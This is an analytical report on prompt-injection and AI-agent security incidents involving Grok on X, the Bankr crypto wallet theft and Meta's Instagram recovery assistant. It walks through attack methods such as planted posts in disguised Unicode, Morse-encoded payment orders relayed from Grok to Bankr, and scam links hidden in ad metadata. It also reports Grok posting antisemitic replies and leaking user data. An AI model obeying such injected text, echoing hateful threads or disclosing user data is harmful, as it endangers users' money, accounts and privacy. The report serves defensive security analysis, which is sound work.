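According to The Decoder, users got the bot to reveal its instruction to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and write as "we". Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that they made the bot repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases, and Gizmodo reported that they got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In the threat against the president, which Willison reproduced, GPT-3 combined the user's instruction with the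 developer's, and the bot promised to overthrow him "if he does not support remote work".

These were direct injections, and most of the users seem to have been joking. But the replies appeared under the company's name, so a stranger could have used the bot to get the company's account banned. The Decoder noted that some replies broke Twitter's rules and should have led to a ban.

### What Grok reads before it replies

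Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in public posts to request a reply in the thread, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues report in *Grok in the Wild* that xAI opened the feature to everyone on X in early August 2025, with tighter limits for people who don't pay. They counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of that month. That week was unusually busy, perhaps because of a marketing video, and their three-month average works out at about 3.9 million a week. Grok answered about 62% of the requests.

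People usually tag Grok in replies to existing posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the feature's first three months and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies in existing threads. Users typically wanted to know whether a post was true, who was in a picture or what something meant.

Suppose someone posts that a town's only bridge has closed. A second person replies that a ferry company bribed the mayor to close it, and a third tags Grok and asks, "Is this true?" Grok needs the earlier posts to work out what "this" refers to, so text from two other people enters its context along with the question.

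Grok may then look for more information. X says on its help page that Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web, and that users can keep their posts out of its answers by making their accounts private. An unofficial copy of Grok 4's tool list, published by Jiangren, also includes tools for fetching threads, viewing images and videos, and reading web pages. To answer the question about the bridge, Grok could therefore read text by people who have never seen the thread.

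Grok may also write a reply in more than one step. xAI published some of Grok's instructions in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* reprints them. In the final step, the model received the user's question and an analysis of the post, and wrote a reply of up to 750 characters. xAI instructed it to treat the analysis as a first internet search and not as its own beliefs.

This arrangement could give some protection, because the step that writes the public reply may never receive the stranger's exact words. But the analysis could repeat an injected instruction or be wrong because of one. The published text doesn't show what protection the earlier step had, and xAI has changed its prompts since.

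### Why a reply seems to have X's backing

Grok replies in public from the official account of a feature built into X, whereas only one person sees a bad answer from Slack AI. Mei and colleagues found that users often treated Grok as a "truth arbiter" that could settle their disputes. Others treated it as an insider who knew how X worked, asking why X had censored their account or whether a group of accounts was a botnet. Some asked Grok to reproach another user for hate speech or other toxic behaviour, and it usually did.

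Grok's speed probably adds to its authority. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared Grok with Community Notes, a system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about displayed a note when the researchers collected the data, so for most of these posts Grok's reply was the only official-looking response that readers could find.

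Readers often can't easily check Grok's answers. Only 30.4% of those in the study named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. X warns on its help page that Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information", but someone reading a thread has little reason to look there. Bobek and colleagues cite a study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time.

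However, a manipulated reply will usually reach few people. Mei and colleagues checked Grok's replies again after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. An attacker who wants a large audience needs another way to get one, such as paying for an advertisement. But an attacker may not need a human audience if other software acts on Grok's replies, as happened in the 2026 theft from a crypto wallet linked to Grok.

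### A planted post, February 2025

Planted posts could change Grok's answers even before X users could tag it in public. In February 2025, Grok 3 apparently searched for relevant posts every time it answered a question. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes how Fabian Stelzer exploited this by publishing a post that contained a made-up word and an instruction. When a later question included the word, the search found Stelzer's post, and Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI tool called Glif.

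Stelzer wrote the instruction in Unicode characters that look like decorative versions of ordinary letters. Willison at first took them for a language such as Thai. Most people would probably ignore such a post, and a keyword filter might miss it, but Grok could still read it.

The post also presented the instruction as a message from the user, claiming the user and Stelzer had agreed that Grok would play along for research. The person asking the question had written no such message, but Grok had no reliable way to tell.

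Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for prompt injection. Anyone with a public account can add to the text that Grok searches, whereas a stranger had to join the tenants' group chat before planting a message there.

However, the made-up word made the demonstration easier, because nobody else had used it and Stelzer's post had no competition in the search results. Nobody would ask about the word by chance, so a real attacker would need a phrase that people do ask about and that few other posts contain, such as the name of a small business or a new cryptocurrency. A planted post about a national election would compete with many thousands of others. Willison's post doesn't report a success rate or a test on a real subject.

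To prevent this kind of attack, xAI would have to stop instructions in retrieved posts from affecting the answer. Converting decorative letters to plain ones would help a filter detect a disguised instruction, but the attacker could reword it. Skipping the search when a question doesn't need one, as X says Grok can do, would at least give attackers fewer opportunities.

### Extremist replies, July 2025

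On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X, some of which invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that X paused Grok's replies that evening. xAI traced the problem to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse.

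Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation that xAI posted from Grok's account on 12 July. xAI's staff had removed parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones caused the replies, and blamed three lines. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, the second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

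A user could exploit a developer's instruction to match a thread's tone without writing any instructions of their own. If three people in a thread post slurs and a fourth tags Grok, a model told to match the tone has three examples to copy. A detector that looks for commands aimed at an AI system would find none in those posts, because the instruction to copy their tone is in the developer's prompt.

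Few users seem to ask Grok directly for abuse. Bobek and colleagues classified only 0.4% of the requests in their sample, which ended in May 2025, as harassment. But at the volume Mei and colleagues measured later that year, that share would be more than 15,000 requests a week, so Grok could produce many abusive replies even if it complied with only a small fraction of them.

xAI's account is plausible for threads that were already hateful. It also fits Elon Musk's complaint on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But it explains some of the other replies less well. Grok had wrongly identified someone as "Cindy Steinberg", apparently using information from far-right troll accounts, according to CBS News. It admitted the mistake several times but went on making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. Hostile users might have encouraged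 the later comments, but the false identification seems to have come from material that Grok retrieved and believed, not from the tone of the thread.

The historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. In its explanation, xAI did not say how many of the offensive replies followed hateful posts, which would have helped settle the disagreement.

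The three lines also omit a change from a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* This change may have mattered less than the old instructions, as xAI's tests would suggest, but xAI's explanation doesn't include the test results.

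Outsiders couldn't easily investigate the fault. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about not being afraid to offend people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. That may be true of the update, but another model might have refused to copy the slurs even with the same instructions.

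Grok's public failure then appeared in its own search results. xAI later said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok could find that answer without anyone planting it. xAI also said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt again to tell Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

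To stop Grok from imitating hateful threads, xAI had to change its own instructions to Grok, because blocking planted instructions wouldn't do that. xAI could also have a separate system check each reply before Grok posts it. Between August and November 2025, Mei and colleagues saw Grok frequently defend its answers and rarely give in to users who were wrong. This suggests that Grok had become less ready to follow users, but the researchers had no similar sample from early July for comparison.

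### Scam links in promoted videos, September 2025

In September 2025, scammers got Grok to post harmful links by asking it a normal question. Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, called the scheme "Grokking" and described it in a series of posts on X that began on 3 September. ForkLog reproduces one of the posts.

X allowed promoted posts to contain text, images and videos but not links, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025). Scammers promoted videos that used adult content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field below the video, which X apparently did not scan. They then replied to their own ad, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the link in clickable form.

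The scammers used Grok as a confused deputy, since X would not let them put a link in the advertisement but let Grok post the same link underneath it. This was not prompt injection. The question was reasonable, and Grok's answer was accurate in that it gave the source listed in the post.

ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* says the links often led to phishing sites, data-stealing malware and other scams. The links looked more trustworthy because they came from Grok's account. TechRepublic's *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware* describes it as a system account that X trusts. A link from Grok could also improve a scam site's reputation and search ranking, according to Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*.

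Notebookcheck also reports Tal's estimate that the promoted posts received from 100,000 to more than 5 million impressions. An impression means only that X displayed the post. Many viewers would not have opened the replies, and no count of clicks or victims is known. Still, the scammers got around the small audience that Grok's replies usually get by paying X to show the video to many people, who could then find the link in Grok's reply below it.

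Tal told X about the scheme. ThaiCERT wrote that fixes were underway, but no public statement from X has been found, so it is unclear what X changed or when. Banning the accounts was not enough, because new ones replaced them, according to Make Tech Easier's *How to Recognize Grokking On X and Avoid Being the Next Victim*. The article also predicted that ordinary viewers would ask Grok about the videos, so the scammers wouldn't need to tag it themselves.

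Training Grok to resist injections would not have stopped these links, and neither would removing the old July instructions, because Grok was correctly answering a question. X could stop them with ordinary software. ThaiCERT recommended scanning every metadata field and filtering links in Grok's replies. X could also forbid Grok to post any link found in a promoted post, which would extend the advertising rule to Grok. Banning all links from Grok would be simpler, but it would remove the sources that let readers check its answers, and most of its answers already lack sources.

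### Leaks from private chats with Grok

People can also talk to Grok privately, and its context may then contain more information about them. In late 2024, Rehberger found that xAI had started adding each user's name, handle and region to the context. In Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, he explained that an attacker could use these details to choose whom to deceive. For example, a document about an election candidate could contain an instruction to give a false summary only to users in the United States. A researcher testing the document in France would get an accurate summary and might conclude that it was safe.

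Rehberger reported several injection problems to xAI, including ways to leak information, and answered its questions over multiple weeks. xAI closed all of his reports as "Informational", according to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. Willison concluded that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa reported that encrypted instructions on a web page could make Grok disclose a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page, according to *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026).

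Adversa had told xAI about the flaw on 3 June, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that xAI acknowledged the report but did not say when it would fix it, and that Adversa raised it again on 4 and 10 August. Grok was still disclosing the data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August. Adversa withheld the full details because xAI had not acted.

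## The theft from Grok's crypto wallet, 2026

On 4 May 2026, Bankr, a service separate from Grok, treated one of Grok's public replies on X as an order and sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $210,000. Grok can't make payments, but Bankr had linked a wallet to Grok's account more than a year earlier, and the money came from that wallet.

### How Grok's account came to hold money

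Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency in ordinary language. A user can tag @bankrbot in an X post and tell it to buy, sell or send tokens. Tokens are units of digital money recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Moving them requires a wallet, which signs each payment with a secret key. According to Privy, the company that supplies Bankr's wallets, users get a new wallet tied to their X account as soon as they interact with @bankrbot.

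Chatbots with X accounts could get wallets too. On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created it on the Base blockchain using Clanker, a tool for launching tokens. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that an account at the time needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from the Bankr community sent them, which meant a stranger could already unlock a function of Grok's wallet by sending it tokens.

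OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes Grok as having "exploited a loophole" to create a wallet. This is misleading because Grok only answered a question about a name, and Bankr's software created the wallet.

Clanker pays a token's creator a share of its trading fees. Bankr had recorded Grok as the creator of DRB, so the fees went to Grok's wallet, partly in DRB and partly in a form of ether, a much larger cryptocurrency. Users got Grok to name 16 more tokens, and within a week the wallet had received more than half a million dollars. By the end of March it held about 1.2% of all DRB, according to mleejr in *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*.

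*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether in fees from its wallet on the day DRB launched. Bankr's anonymous founder, who uses the name Deployer, then made Bankr ignore Grok's posts, and told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds". Clanker kept paying fees into the wallet automatically, so the balance grew even though nobody managed it. mleejr asked whether xAI would keep Grok's X account secure, since its login details were the wallet's only protection, but the thief in 2026 didn't need them.

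### What happened on 4 May

By most accounts, the thief began by sending Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT, a unique token that worked like a membership card. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the NFT activated the wallet's full transfer abilities. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, adds that it removed the standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* agrees that the NFT expanded the wallet's transfer privileges, but reports that the attacker identified it in the wallet beforehand and doesn't say who sent it.

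This account of the first step is therefore the press's reconstruction. The blockchain should show who sent the NFT, but none of these articles gives the transaction. The membership may well have mattered, because HivemindOS's copy of Bankr's documentation says that users need a Bankr Club subscription or prepaid credits before they can transact. The copy doesn't mention that any limits are removed.

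The thief then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. The account of this step also comes from press reports, because the thief deleted the post and CryptoSlate could not examine it. CryptoSlate says the post may have contained formatting tricks as well as Morse code.

Grok reportedly replied in plain English with text that tagged @bankrbot and told it to send 3 billion DRB to a particular address. Bankr's statement supports the main claim that someone used prompt injection to get Grok to issue a transfer instruction, but not the details of the Morse message.

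The evidence for the payment itself is much stronger. Bankr reported the transfer on X, and the Base blockchain has a record of it, though the record does not show why Bankr moved the tokens. According to BeInCrypto, Bankr signed and broadcast the transaction, and the attack did not depend on a flaw in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

The thief quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the thief's X profile disappeared within minutes. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* reports that the price of DRB collapsed, so holders with no connection to Grok's wallet also lost money, at least for a time.

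### How much was lost and returned

All the estimates of the loss refer to the same 3 billion DRB. A total of $150,000 works out to 0.005 cents per token, and Cryptoast's figure of about $210,000 to 0.007 cents. BeInCrypto uses $150,000 in its headline but values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The higher figure is a reasonable middle estimate, since it falls within both CryptoSlate's range of $155,000 to $200,000 and the narrower range in AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit*. The thief may have received less, because selling so many tokens at once lowers the price.

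Deployer said 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. That 20% was worth about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation. CryptoSlate relays reports that the thief kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay people for reporting security flaws.

That description is generous, because the attacker sold the tokens immediately. The DRB Task Force, which disputed Bankr's account, called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Rivera Campos also says the money came back only after people had identified the attacker.

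The 80% figure is fairly well supported, because Bankr and the DRB Task Force both used it even though they disagreed about how the return happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the funds more vaguely as "later returned or converted". If the thief repaid in another currency, the share returned depends on the DRB price used.

### Why a translation became a payment

Suppose a bank makes any payment it hears a customer order aloud. A stranger asks a customer to translate a Finnish sentence that orders a payment to the stranger. The customer says the correct English translation aloud, and the bank sends the money because it wrongly assumes that anyone who says the words wants to make the payment.

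Bankr made the same mistake. It could rely on X to show that the post came from Grok's account, but not that the account's owner wanted to pay anyone. This difference rarely matters for most accounts, because people don't usually post payment orders at a stranger's request, but Grok writes replies for anyone who tags it. Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", but the thief never controlled the account and only had to influence one reply.

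Bankr therefore had no authorisation check to distinguish Grok's words from its owner's consent, much as Instagram's recovery assistant had no check on who owned an account. Bankr also said it didn't hold the wallet's keys. Vadim, an AI agent specialist quoted by Cryptoast, argued that Bankr had operational control because it executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. Both could be right, since Privy's servers can store a key while Bankr's software determines which payments to request. Control over those requests mattered more in this theft than where the key was stored.

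It is less clear how far the thief tricked Grok. If the post asked only for a translation, Grok carried out an ordinary request. According to the AI Incident Database, the user asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot, which a more cautious model might have refused. The post would probably settle this, but it has been deleted. Either way, Grok's reply would have been harmless if Bankr had ignored it.

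Rivera Campos argues that Morse code made the request look harmless to Grok's safety layer. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see which checks Grok ran. Peaster describes the first theft, in March 2025, without mentioning any encoding, so Morse code may not have been necessary. But it may have kept Bankr from recognising the order in the thief's own post. If Bankr had recognised it, it would presumably have applied the order to the thief's own wallet.

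Passing the message from one AI system to another also hid its origin. A stranger sent Grok a puzzle containing an encoded order, and Bankr then received a clear order from an account with a wallet. Even a good filter could easily miss the problem if it examined only one of the two messages.

X's records still showed that Grok's post was a reply to the thief's. Bankr could have used them to treat any order in a Grok reply as coming from the person Grok was answering. The thief would then have been trying to send 3 billion DRB from their own wallet.

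### Which controls would have stopped it

Bankr had recognised the danger a year earlier. Deployer said that an older version of its agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent prompt injections from passing between LLMs, but that Bankr did not carry this safeguard over when it rewrote the agent. The Block and Peaster had both reported the safeguard in March 2025, so there is little doubt that it existed. The explanation for why it was missing rests on Deployer's word, though the transfer shows that no effective block on Grok's replies was in place on 4 May. Bankr could have caught the omission after the rewrite by simulating a payment order from Grok and checking that the agent ignored it.

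Bankr has added a stronger block on Grok's account. The block is sensible, but it doesn't cover any other chatbot that posts what strangers ask for and acquired a wallet in the same way. Deployer also pointed users to API key restrictions and a setting that stops Bankr from acting on X replies. The API key restrictions would not have helped, because the thief gave the order through X. The reply setting would have helped, but someone had to turn it on, and Deployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI.

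Other controls could have interrupted the theft at different points:

| Control | Step it would have stopped | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The owner must accept a membership before it takes effect | The gift of the NFT, if it was a gift | Orders to a wallet that is already a member |
| Grok does not publish text that tags a payment bot | Grok's reply | Orders to bots that xAI doesn't know about |
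| Spending limit | The transfer, because of its size | Small thefts |
| Approved recipients | The transfer, because of its destination | Harmful trades that are not transfers |
| Human confirmation | The transfer, if the person refused it | Payments approved carelessly |

Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Under those limits, a thief would have needed 348 days to take $174,000. The limits either did not exist on 4 May or did not apply to Grok's wallet, perhaps because of the membership NFT. A limit still allows small thefts, but it gives people time to notice and pause the wallet. This is particularly useful for cryptocurrency because nobody could simply cancel the DRB transfer, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a payment.

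A list of approved recipients would have blocked a payment of any size to the thief, unless the thief's address was on it. Bankr offers such a list but leaves it off by default. The list has a waiting period, which should prevent a thief from using one injected order to add an address and another to pay it immediately. However, the list only covers transfers, so a thief could instead create a worthless token, order the wallet to buy it, and sell their own supply at the higher price. A spending limit could restrict that purchase.

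Both controls work best as authorisation checks outside the LLM, as CryptoSlate recommends for recipient lists.

Human confirmation is more flexible, because a person can approve an unusual but legitimate payment and reject a small illegitimate one. But Grok's wallet had no obvious person to ask. If Bankr had posted a confirmation request in the thread, Grok might have answered it, and the thief could have tagged Grok again and asked it to confirm. Bankr would need to send the request to a named person somewhere Grok couldn't reply, and cancel the payment if nobody answered.

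## Instagram's account recovery assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to email addresses the attackers controlled. As with the Bankr transfer, the software acted on a request without confirming that it came from the owner. This attack had more victims, most of whom had probably never used the assistant.

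### Why Meta automated account recovery

People who have lost access to an account can't prove who they are by logging in, so the company has to rely on other evidence. It can mistakenly reject the real owner or admit an impostor.

Meta had been under pressure over account recovery for years. In March 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to the company about a rise in takeovers of Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta* (2024), a press release from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). They quoted several victims in the letter, NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024). One could not recover an account because the hacker had changed its phone number and email address. Another, who ran a business through Instagram, had written to Meta and filled in the help centre's forms but got no answer.

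A class action followed in September 2024. In the *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs argued that Meta did nothing for hacked users because it had laid off much of its support staff in late 2022 and early 2023. Citing the attorneys general, they also said takeover complaints had risen 270% to 740% in a single year, apparently the range across states. The letter and the lawsuit were warnings about takeovers and poor support, not about AI, but they help explain why Meta wanted a faster way to help people.

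Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant, at first only on Facebook. It had also updated its recovery process to recognise people's usual devices and locations, and some users could now record a selfie video to prove their identity. Meta said the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%.

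On 19 March 2026, Meta began a wide rollout of the assistant on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The assistant could answer questions on both apps. On Facebook it could also reset passwords and update profile settings, and Meta planned to bring these functions to Instagram. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing contact information as a function. Meta had started offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

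This last step was the riskiest because a logged-out user who asks for help with an account could be anyone who knows its username. A logged-in user has usually entered a password at some point, which is some evidence that they own the account.

### How the takeovers worked

According to Krebs on Security (2026), pro-Iran hackers posted a video of the method on Telegram. The attacker first used a VPN, which routes internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, to appear to be in or near the target's home town. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that this was necessary because Meta's system used the account holder's location to determine whether to offer help.

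The attacker then requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the support assistant, and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker choose a new password.

The code proved only that the person in the chat could read email at the new address, which they had supplied themselves. A code sent to the address already on the account would have been some evidence of ownership.

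According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first detailed report of the attack, the message in one video was a few short sentences with no hidden text or invented emergency. The hacker gave the target's username and a new email address, promised to pass on the code, and said thank you.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the attack slightly differently. Meta wrote that the system sent a password reset link, not a code, to an address that didn't belong to the account, and didn't mention linking the new address first. The tool may have offered both routes, or the video may show a step that Meta left out. In both versions, the attacker received a way to set a new password at an address the owner had never used.

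Several well-known accounts posted strange messages or changed hands at about the same time, but the evidence connecting them to the assistant varies. Isaac and Tan (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that internal Meta documents they had seen listed the home security company SimpliSafe and a senior Space Force official among the affected accounts. The official's account had posted pro-Iran messages.

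It is less clear whether the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017, was hacked in the same attack. Isaac and Tan treat it as part of that attack, and GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, which excerpts a version of their report, lists it among the affected accounts. Engadget reports that Meta confirmed the hack to TMZ but did not explain how it happened. Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts* reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone disputed claims that the company's AI had helped hackers take over world leaders' accounts. The timing and the pro-Iran posts make a connection likely, but Meta has not publicly confirmed one.

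Many of the attackers were probably more interested in money than politics. Short usernames are valuable, and the hackers behind the Telegram video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. The internal documents show that more than 3,500 of the affected accounts had their usernames taken over and changed, which supports the idea of a trade in names.

### How many accounts, and where

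The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists an official total of 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Meta told Nebraska that 37 people there were affected. It counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this count an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total of 20,225.

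It's unclear whether this figure covers only the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says it does, but gives no basis. Maine's form has a field for the total number of people affected, "including residents", and doesn't limit the total to Americans.

The state figures suggest that the 20,225 victims included people outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, so they should have had about 200 victims if all 20,225 were Americans spread evenly across the country. They had 67, and at that rate there would have been about 6,700 victims in the whole United States and about 800 more in Canada.

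There are reasons to doubt this estimate. Attackers who wanted famous accounts and valuable names may have found more of them in California or New York than in Nebraska. Meta also said in March that it was starting to help logged-out users only in selected US and Canadian cases, although it planned to expand to other countries soon. Meta submitted a sample notice to California, but this doesn't show whether the estimate is right. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* explains that companies must submit one when they notify more than 500 Californians, and California would have had more than 700 victims even at the lower rate. The total is probably worldwide, but Meta has not said so.

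The larger figure, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, comes from documents that Isaac and Tan saw. According to those documents, hackers breached 20,000 of these accounts. The 20,000 is almost certainly the 20,225 in Maine's listing, rounded down, so the two totals don't conflict.

The attackers affected the remaining 14,000 or so accounts but, by Meta's count, didn't enter them. Most likely, they reset the password but either couldn't log in because the account had two-factor authentication or never tried. This is an inference, because Isaac and Tan don't give Meta's definition of "affected". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) therefore overstates the number in its headline, since the attack exposed owners' data in only about 20,000 accounts.

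Intruders could have seen those owners' email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and direct messages, and might also have been able to enter linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, in addition to the password. Early reports said the attack defeated it. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) claimed in its headline that hackers had "Bypassed 2FA with Prompt Injection", and Engadget reported that the assistant made takeovers easy even for accounts with 2FA. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that changing the email address let the hackers complete the two-factor step.

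Meta wrote in its letter that someone who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who posted the video also said their method failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, which includes 2FA. Krebs concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

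Meta and the hackers had different motives, so their agreement is good evidence. Meta had reason to play down the attack, while hackers advertising a method had reason to claim that it worked on more accounts. The early reports may have confused the code that the assistant sent to the attacker at the new email address with the code that 2FA requires at login, since both are short codes that a person types in to continue.

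Meta's total of 20,225 excludes accounts with 2FA by definition, so we can't use it to check whether the attackers entered any of them.

Even when 2FA kept an attacker out, the attacker could still have changed the password, so the owner's old one would no longer work. Tangermann quotes Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, who posted that her password no longer worked and seemed to have been changed without her knowledge. She didn't know whether this was an attack or a fault at Meta, and it isn't clear whether she had 2FA.

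### When it started and when Meta fixed it

Maine lists 17 April 2026 as the date of the breach. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), written for affected users, gives a range from 17 April to 31 May, when the company discovered the problem.

Hackers may have known about the flaw before 17 April. Engadget cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. GigaLaw's excerpt of the New York Times article says hackers discovered the bug in March, but the text reprinted in Malaysia's The Star says May, beneath a photo caption that says March. May is too late if Meta's dates are right, but March is plausible because Meta had already started using the assistant for login problems by then. 17 April may be the date of the earliest takeover Meta could identify.

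The reports of the fix also differ, partly because they describe different events. Krebs on Security, citing The CyberSec Guru, reported an emergency patch over the weekend of 30 and 31 May. On 1 June, Stone posted that Meta had resolved the issue. Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the tool on 31 May, which is consistent with both statements.

But disabling the tool didn't repair the faulty check. On 5 June Meta wrote that it would fix the check before relaunching the tool. By 10 June, Isaac and Tan had a statement from Stone that Meta had dealt with the underlying cause, and in its 12 June notice the company told users it had fixed the bug. The attack route therefore probably closed on 31 May, and Meta repaired the check within the following twelve days.

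Some people said the hacks were continuing in the first week of June, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Attackers who had already changed a password could have kept using the account until Meta secured it, so these reports don't necessarily mean that the assistant was still sending resets.

### Whether it was prompt injection

The CyberSec Guru used the term "prompt injection" in its headline about the incident. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called it a type of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Willison (2026), who had proposed the term in 2022, disagreed in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, writing that this one "hardly even qualifies".

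The argument for calling this prompt injection is that someone typed instructions that got the assistant to give strangers access to other people's accounts, which Meta obviously didn't intend. But under a definition that broad, lying to any AI system would count as prompt injection, even if the system kept following its developer's instructions.

In Goodside's first example, the prompt asked GPT-3 for a translation and the injected text told it to do something else. On Instagram, Meta wanted the assistant to help locked-out people reset their passwords, and the attackers asked for a reset while falsely claiming to own the account. Checking that claim was the responsibility of ordinary software, which had the owner's address on record.

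The same attack could also work on a system with no language model. Suppose Instagram had replaced the chat with a web page that had one box for a username and another for an email address. If the software behind the page didn't check that the address matched the one on the account, anyone could have used it to steal accounts, and nobody would call that prompt injection.

Willison's view therefore seems right, if Meta's account of the bug is accurate. Outsiders haven't seen the code or the assistant's system prompt. If the system prompt included an instruction never to use a new email address, and a user talked the assistant into using one anyway, prompt injection would be a better description. An authorisation check would still have been missing, because a rule that exists only in a prompt doesn't count as one.

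Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in "a separate code path" had stopped the system from matching the email address with the account. Stone told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

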